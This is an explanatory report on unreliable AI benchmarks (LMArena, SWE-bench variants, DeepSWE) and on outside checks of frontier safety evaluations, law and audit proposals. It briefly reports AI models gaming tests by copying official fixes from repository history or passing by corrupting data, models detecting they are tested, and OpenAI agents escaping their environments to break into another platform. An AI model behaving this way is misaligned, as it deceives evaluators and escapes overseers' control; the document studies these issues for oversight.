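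Before launching Llama 4, Meta had tested many other versions on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers also sampled live contests and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They counted 27 private Meta models on the site shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. A company could test several versions and publish only the best score. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

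Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, because a different set of visitors would have voted differently. The version with the highest rating is probably one that had good luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then:

expected best rating = true rating + *c* × *σ*

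Here *c* rises with the number of versions, from 0 for one version to about 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, which allows an estimate of *σ*. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, *σ* is about 11, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high. That is equivalent to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, but it might raise a model five places, since four other models ranked between the two identical entries, which were only 17 points apart. It would not explain a difference of 30 places between two versions of Llama 4.

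In practice, the versions also differ in quality. Two candidate versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may have reflected a difference in quality.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed most of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions | The policy had been public since March 2024, anyone could submit models, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025 |
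| Size of the advantage | Around 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading as new votes arrive |
| Identical models | Their ratings differed | The difference was within the margin of error |
| Share of the data | Fully open-source models received 8.9% | Open models made up 40.9%, counting those like Llama |
| Training on LMArena data | Raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | That was on a separate 500-question test marked by an AI |

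LMArena was right about the simulation, whose result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper puts the advantage at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's own estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so testing 27 equally good versions would give an advantage of about 10 points. LMArena was also right that the scores of the two identical entries differed by no more than chance would produce. But a company that publishes only its best score can gain an advantage from chance alone.

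The dispute about open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues put models that people can download but that are not fully open-source in a separate group, at 29.7%. Adding the fully open-source models to this group gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena didn't dispute the estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. It said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

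LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet it had ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not download.

LMArena promised to label a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the label until the model received 2,000 new votes. This is a sensible remedy because new votes are free of the selection effect, but a company could still test ten versions without getting the label. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score.

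### Small leads on other leaderboards

The same problem affects benchmarks with fixed questions, but there the errors are related, because similar versions of a model tend to fail the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related versions require the same margin of victory as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

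Even without private testing, many published leads are too small to be strong evidence that one model is better than another. Yang and Chen found that the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant in 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Seven of the 13 increases in its top score during 2025 were smaller than the amount by which luck probably inflates the current leaders' scores. Halving that inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

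### SWE-bench Verified and the leaked answers

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Tests hidden from the model then check whether the fix works. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it published the 500 it considered sound as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers quoted scores on it for the next 18 months.

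In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* urged AI developers to stop reporting scores on that benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required details the task description didn't mention. In one case, a correct fix would fail unless the model happened to give a new function the same name the original programmer had used.

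OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tasks are likely to be more common among those a good model fails. The audit shows that at least 16% of the 500 tasks were flawed, but not how many of the other 362 were.

Benchmark scores can be too low because the tests are unfair, or too high because a model saw the answers in training. To check for the second problem, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks. Google's model gave such details when given only a task's identification number.

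This need not mean that anyone cheated, because developers train their models on huge amounts of public code, which can include these projects and their later repairs. Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had rated the risk of such contamination as high. They were less worried about unfair tasks, estimating that only 5% to 10% were flawed.

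OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaked answers were worth, but later scores offer some evidence. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review published in August, lists a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model with that score fails 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. It had probably seen some of the answers or become good at guessing what the hidden tests required.

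### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks come from projects with restrictive licences, which Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* describes as a legal deterrent to using the code for training. OpenAI had checked the benchmark for leaked answers and found fewer than in the old one, but it audited the quality of the tasks only after recommending it.

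An outsider found flaws in SWE-Bench Pro more quickly. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's announcement, described an audit of 100 random tasks. Many of the tests hardly checked the feature the model was supposed to add, and one test would have failed any correct implementation. A commenter later checked the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported the problem to the maintainers, but got no reply.

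In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published another audit along with its rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. An AI judge made these assessments, so they are open to some doubt.

Datacurve also found that each task's files included the project's later history, which contained the official fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had looked up the fix in about 18% of the cases it passed in the sample, while OpenAI's two latest models never did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because models could copy solutions this way.

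OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and that a separate review by engineers found 249. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the lower count is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored only 73%.

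### Testing the tests

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, whose tests had accepted wrong solutions only 0.3% of the time in Datacurve's audit. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which used an AI model to judge the quality of benchmarks' tests, accepted 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of SWE-bench Pro's 731. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) still found faults in DeepSWE in *TestJack*. For each solution that had passed, an AI agent listed what the task required and wrote new tests for anything the solution might have missed. The researchers kept a new test only if the official solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required what the test checked.

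In one DeepSWE task, the original tests checked only the length of some compressed data, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by cutting the data short, which corrupted it. Across five benchmarks, including DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of passing solutions broke a requirement, and removing them lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The lower figure is not the true rate either, because the researchers rechecked only solutions that had passed and so could not restore correct ones that unfair tests had rejected.

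Independent testers also get lower scores when they run the original tests themselves. *Vibe Coding* puts the best result in Scale AI's own runs of SWE-bench Pro at roughly 59% to 61%, compared with 80% in developers' reports. The two figures may not cover the same models, and scores also depend heavily on the software that lets a model open files and run commands. Brand and Denain measured a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% using different software. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, runs every model with the same basic software, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes the comparison fairer but may understate the performance customers get from a developer's own coding tool.

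### Who had reason to expose the errors

Outsiders caught the Llama 4 mismatch within days because they could download the model and compare it with the one on LMArena. If Meta had offered the model only through its own website, proving the difference would have been harder. Private testing went on longer because only LMArena and the companies involved could see all the scores.

Most of those who exposed the larger problems had something to gain. Cohere competes on LMArena, and Datacurve was launching a rival to the benchmark it criticised. OpenAI's interests were more mixed. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified discredited a test that it had helped create and on which its own models had scored well. But its Codex coding tool had scored only 31 on the SWE-bench Pro part of Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook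 Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's criticism still looks sound, since people with no known stake in the ranking had found similar faults.

A developer at the top of a flawed benchmark has much less reason to examine it, because reporting that the test is broken would devalue its own best result. If the answers have leaked to every model, its rivals would devalue their results too by reporting the flaw. The phone makers that gave benchmark apps special treatment had a similar reason not to expose one another. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark was already becoming less useful for advertising a new model.

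A benchmark is easier to correct when someone maintains it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, used AI agents to find faulty tasks after release, reviewed the proposed repairs and issued a corrected version. Old scores are harder to correct. SPEC could attach a warning to Intel's inflated results because it published them, but nobody can do that for scores in an AI developer's own announcements.

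## Safety evaluations of frontier AI models and proposals for checking them

Outsiders can rerun many benchmarks, but they usually can't repeat a safety evaluation, because the developer keeps much of the evidence confidential. A mistaken evaluation may also put people at risk who have never used the model.

The developer also has more at stake in the result. A reassuring result lets it go ahead with a model, while an alarming one can mean delay or expensive safeguards. An alarming result can also help advertise the model, since a model that can break into computer systems is also very good at programming. But a developer can advertise these abilities and still conclude that the risk is low.

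Customers put little pressure on developers to get safety evaluations right. A company that uses a model to write software would not notice if the same model could help a novice make a biological weapon, just as Volkswagen's customers could not detect the extra pollution from their cars.

### Claims without an answer key

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that a safety evaluation can be an argument rather than a score. Part of it deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. One was that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another was that a model was very unlikely to be severely and broadly misaligned without the company knowing. Anthropic also had to claim that it had considered enough of the ways things could go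 wrong.

Nobody can mark a safety claim about a frontier model right or wrong the way a computer marks the answer to a programming problem. A reviewer has to weigh the test results and arguments about what the tests may have missed. Anthropic included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this hardly counts as external validation. Recent models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warned in March that this could weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests.

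Companies have good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret. A detailed account of how a model performed on weapons questions might help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions commercially sensitive information, such as how the company trains its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details should stay confidential, but point out that readers can rarely tell from published information whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result.

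### METR's October review

In October 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The researchers put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

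A verdict that depends on a model's limited ability gets weaker as new models become more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the case for it, which a headline such as "outside experts confirm low risk" would leave out.

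The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Evolv, which makes weapon scanners, had also kept its worst test results out of the version it released. But Anthropic, unlike Evolv, gave the withheld material to critics and let them publish their opinion of it.

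Under the terms of the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues also changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed the text. That is encouraging, but if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review, the public might never have learned that it existed. The review was also fairly light, because the researchers worked only from the report and could not inspect the systems it described.

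### How fast AI was speeding up research

METR looked much more deeply at a second question, how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix a new model's dangers. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

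Between August and November 2026, Anthropic's public position and the evidence developed as follows. The details of the private report come from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Date | Source | Estimate of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private version | Just below 2, though more than 2 "seems plausible" |
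| 5 November | METR | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share-offering document | Threshold met, because of what it expected from future models |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

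The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence was arguably true. But readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was still some way from the threshold, when the company privately thought it might have passed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR had also warned about this in its spring review of Anthropic's previous risk report, objecting that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. It also doubted the surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. Its doubt was reasonable, because in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were estimating a roughly twelvefold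 gain in their own work in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

METR's own figure is far from exact. It rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to Brinsa, other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Anthropic also had a slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later change. METR based its judgement on other evidence too, but readers can't assess most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up.

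That reason is commercial, but it is also a safety reason if faster AI development is dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of the access but thought Congress should demand the full report. A subpoena could let people see the evidence without the company's permission, although legislators would need help to understand it.

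Detection took only about three months, much less than in the hip implant or Horizon cases, because Anthropic handed over the private report. METR could not have compelled it to do so, and nobody has made a similar comparison for developers that have not shared their private estimates.

### Whether METR can act as a check

Anthropic offered better terms from October, giving a team of six from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff. According to Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It kept the right to redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks.

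Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison in September, when the company first announced the plan, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of such companies, which might require an accountant to decline an audit.

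The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine the bank or close it, but METR can only publish. The objection about closeness is weaker, given how critical METR's reviews have been. METR has also traditionally declined payment from developers for its evaluations, so the usual danger of an auditor being paid by the company it audits is smaller. But METR depends on developers for access, and the fear of losing it could have a similar effect.

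Other developers have made weaker commitments. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each company still decides whom to invite and what to show them.

### California's ban on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

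SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no false statements about whether they do. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other things, but must keep the full versions for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check the assessment.

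The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest developer that relied on an unsuitable test would often be exempt, whereas the Federal Trade Commission can act against any objective advertising claim that lacks a reasonable basis. Even deliberately careful wording could be hard to punish. If a company writes that a factor is "not yet" 2 when its private estimate is 1.97, a prosecutor would have to argue that a true statement misled the public.

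Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework rules. An insider who reports a violation receives no share of the penalty, unlike the whistleblowers who sued over health-record software. The act does prohibit retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for their concerns. Similar protection did not visibly encourage employees to expose corporate fraud after 2002.

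The first prominent accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. The two disagreed about what the framework meant, and a company that writes its own rules can make them vague enough to win such arguments. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

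### European duties

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them by up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

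A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that follow it send the EU's AI Office a safety report for each model. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still meet the act's requirements.

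The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and appoint experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Among other offences, developers can be fined for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, even if they did so through carelessness. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

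These powers most resemble those that worked against Volkswagen, because the regulator can ask its own questions and run its own tests, but they are only a few months old. The AI Office would also need specialists who can dispute a developer's account of its own models, and it has to compete for them with employers that pay far more.

### What the nonprofits' lawsuit alleges

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

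Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* resembles a case about false safety claims, but it is not one. The plaintiffs open with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments and broke into another company's platform. They say OpenAI discovered this only days later. They then quote the AI companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

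The plaintiffs argue that these warnings are correct, and accuse the companies of building systems they don't understand and can't reliably control. To make this argument, the plaintiffs don't have to show that any published safety evaluation was false or that a company hid a bad result. If anything, they are using the developers' candour against them, which could make other companies' lawyers more cautious about what executives say.

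California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so plaintiffs don't have to prove deception. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. Nonprofits can sometimes meet this test by showing that they diverted staff time to deal with it. Private plaintiffs can win court orders and the return of money but not damages, and a judge may hesitate to use this law to halt an industry.

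If the case is not dismissed early, the plaintiffs could demand internal test records well before a verdict, as the subpostmasters did with Fujitsu's error log. Those records might be the most useful result of the case for outsiders who want to check safety evaluations.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several proposals would make outside checks routine, so that they no longer depend on invitations or lawsuits. In the best-known version, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called *independent verification organisations*, to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a related scheme, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

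Supporters of private verification argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that statutory rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers could hire specialists and compete to develop better tests. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes four attempts to put private verification into practice.

| Place | Proposal | Status |
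|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026, with no sign of passage since |
| California | SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut | A pilot lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
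| Virginia | A state commission is to study the idea | Study ordered |

If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

Weil's main objection is that the companies being audited would again typically pay the verifiers, who would compete to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did. The government could revoke the licences of verifiers that pass everyone, but Weil argues that it would need enough expertise to second-guess them, and the reason for the scheme is that governments are thought to lack that expertise.

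That argument is slightly overstated, because a regulator that rechecks a sample of certificates needs fewer experts than one that examines every model, and assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Both measures were part of the reforms that worked in Gujarat. But if two competent verifiers disagree about whether a model hides its abilities, a regulator has no instrument to determine which is right.

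Certification matters more when it brings legal protection. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from injury claims, much as federal approval blocks some lawsuits over medical devices. Weil objects that such a shield gives developers a reason to do whatever earns the certificate and little reason to do more. Supporters could answer that developers need some reward for submitting to inspection. Under Connecticut's compromise, a certificate counts in the developer's favour but does not end the case. How much it helps will depend on how judges and juries treat it, and no verifier has a track record yet for them to consider.

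### Audits with different levels of assurance

A certificate gives a yes or no, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly examine a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives them more confidential information and a view of the whole company, including models it uses only internally.
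- **Levels 3 and 4** would take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2, in the near term, for those closest to the state of the art. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. On this scale, METR's October review probably belongs at level 1, while its work on research acceleration was closer to level 2. METR saw internal measurements and interviewed staff, but it could not have ruled out deception because Anthropic could decline its requests.

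The labels would help readers who are now told only that a company "worked with independent evaluators". Brundage and colleagues also propose that conclusions expire when their underlying assumptions no longer hold. An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model, and nobody should treat a July assessment as covering a model trained in October.

To deal with lenient auditors, the proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, like the one the US created for accountants after Enron. It urges immediate work on alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors, but does not settle on one. Some contributors work for organisations that might sell or perform such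 audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the market growing. That doesn't make the scheme wrong, and the contributors also include Ball and Weil, who disagree about who should do the checking.

A deeper objection is that there may be little to audit yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Without agreed rules like those accountants apply to a company's books, a safety auditor would often be giving an opinion.

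Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants developers to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Brundage and colleagues argue, in effect, that much of it can't safely be made public and needs experts to interpret it. Both could be right about different material. Tests of a model's weapons-related capabilities are dangerous to publish in full, but a company can often safely publish its reasoning about why a test is sensitive enough to detect them. The harder cases are measurements like those behind METR's November estimate, which the public most needs to see but a rival might profit from.

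### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil proposes that insurers do the verifying. Developers would have to carry insurance for harm they cause to others, and the insurer would examine their models before setting a price. Insurers would lose money on claims if they underestimated the danger and lose customers if they exaggerated it. Fire insurers had the same motive when they paid for Underwriters Laboratories. The government would set minimum coverage and make sure that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge which models are safe.

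More open developers could pay lower premiums, since insurers charge more for risks they can't assess. Weil proposes one-year policies that cover a developer's whole business. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let people download a model, would prompt a new assessment. Weil answers the objection that insurers have no history of AI disasters to work from by arguing that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss records.

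Insurance gives much less incentive to prevent the largest disasters, as Weil acknowledges. For any possible event:

expected payout = probability × the loss or the insurer's limit, whichever is smaller

In a hypothetical example, a developer has an insurance policy that pays at most $10 billion. Each year, the developer has a 5% chance of causing ordinary damage worth $200 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion, Weil's figure for what Covid-19 cost the United States. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for the ordinary damage but, because of the limit, only $1 million for the catastrophe, whose expected harm is $1.6 billion a year. Halving the risk of catastrophe would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year but cut the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000.

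Weil answers that many precautions, such as stronger security and closer monitoring of agents, would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of disaster. Weil cites OpenAI's July incident as a small failure with the same causes as a large one. The argument is plausible for escaped agents but less convincing for help with biological weapons, which might produce no claims until the first attack, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for the relevant tests.

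For the remaining risk, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, which would give each a reason to watch the others. The government could also help cover private insurers' losses. Its terrorism insurance scheme caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of $16 trillion, though Congress could raise the cap. Insurers would have to publish their risk assessments and be held accountable for false ones.

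The scheme also depends on liability law. An insurer pays only if victims can show that a model caused their injury and that the developer is responsible, and patients harmed by misleading oximeter readings could seldom prove anything similar. Governments would still have to make some technical judgements, because setting the minimum cover requires an estimate of how large the harms could be. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to let them. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in its November share-offering document that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

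Weil's most unusual suggestion is that courts should award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer risked. The developer would then pay while it could still afford to and few people had been harmed. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and the best evidence would probably be the developer's own safety evaluations. A developer that expected such a trial would therefore have another reason to keep those evaluations reassuring.
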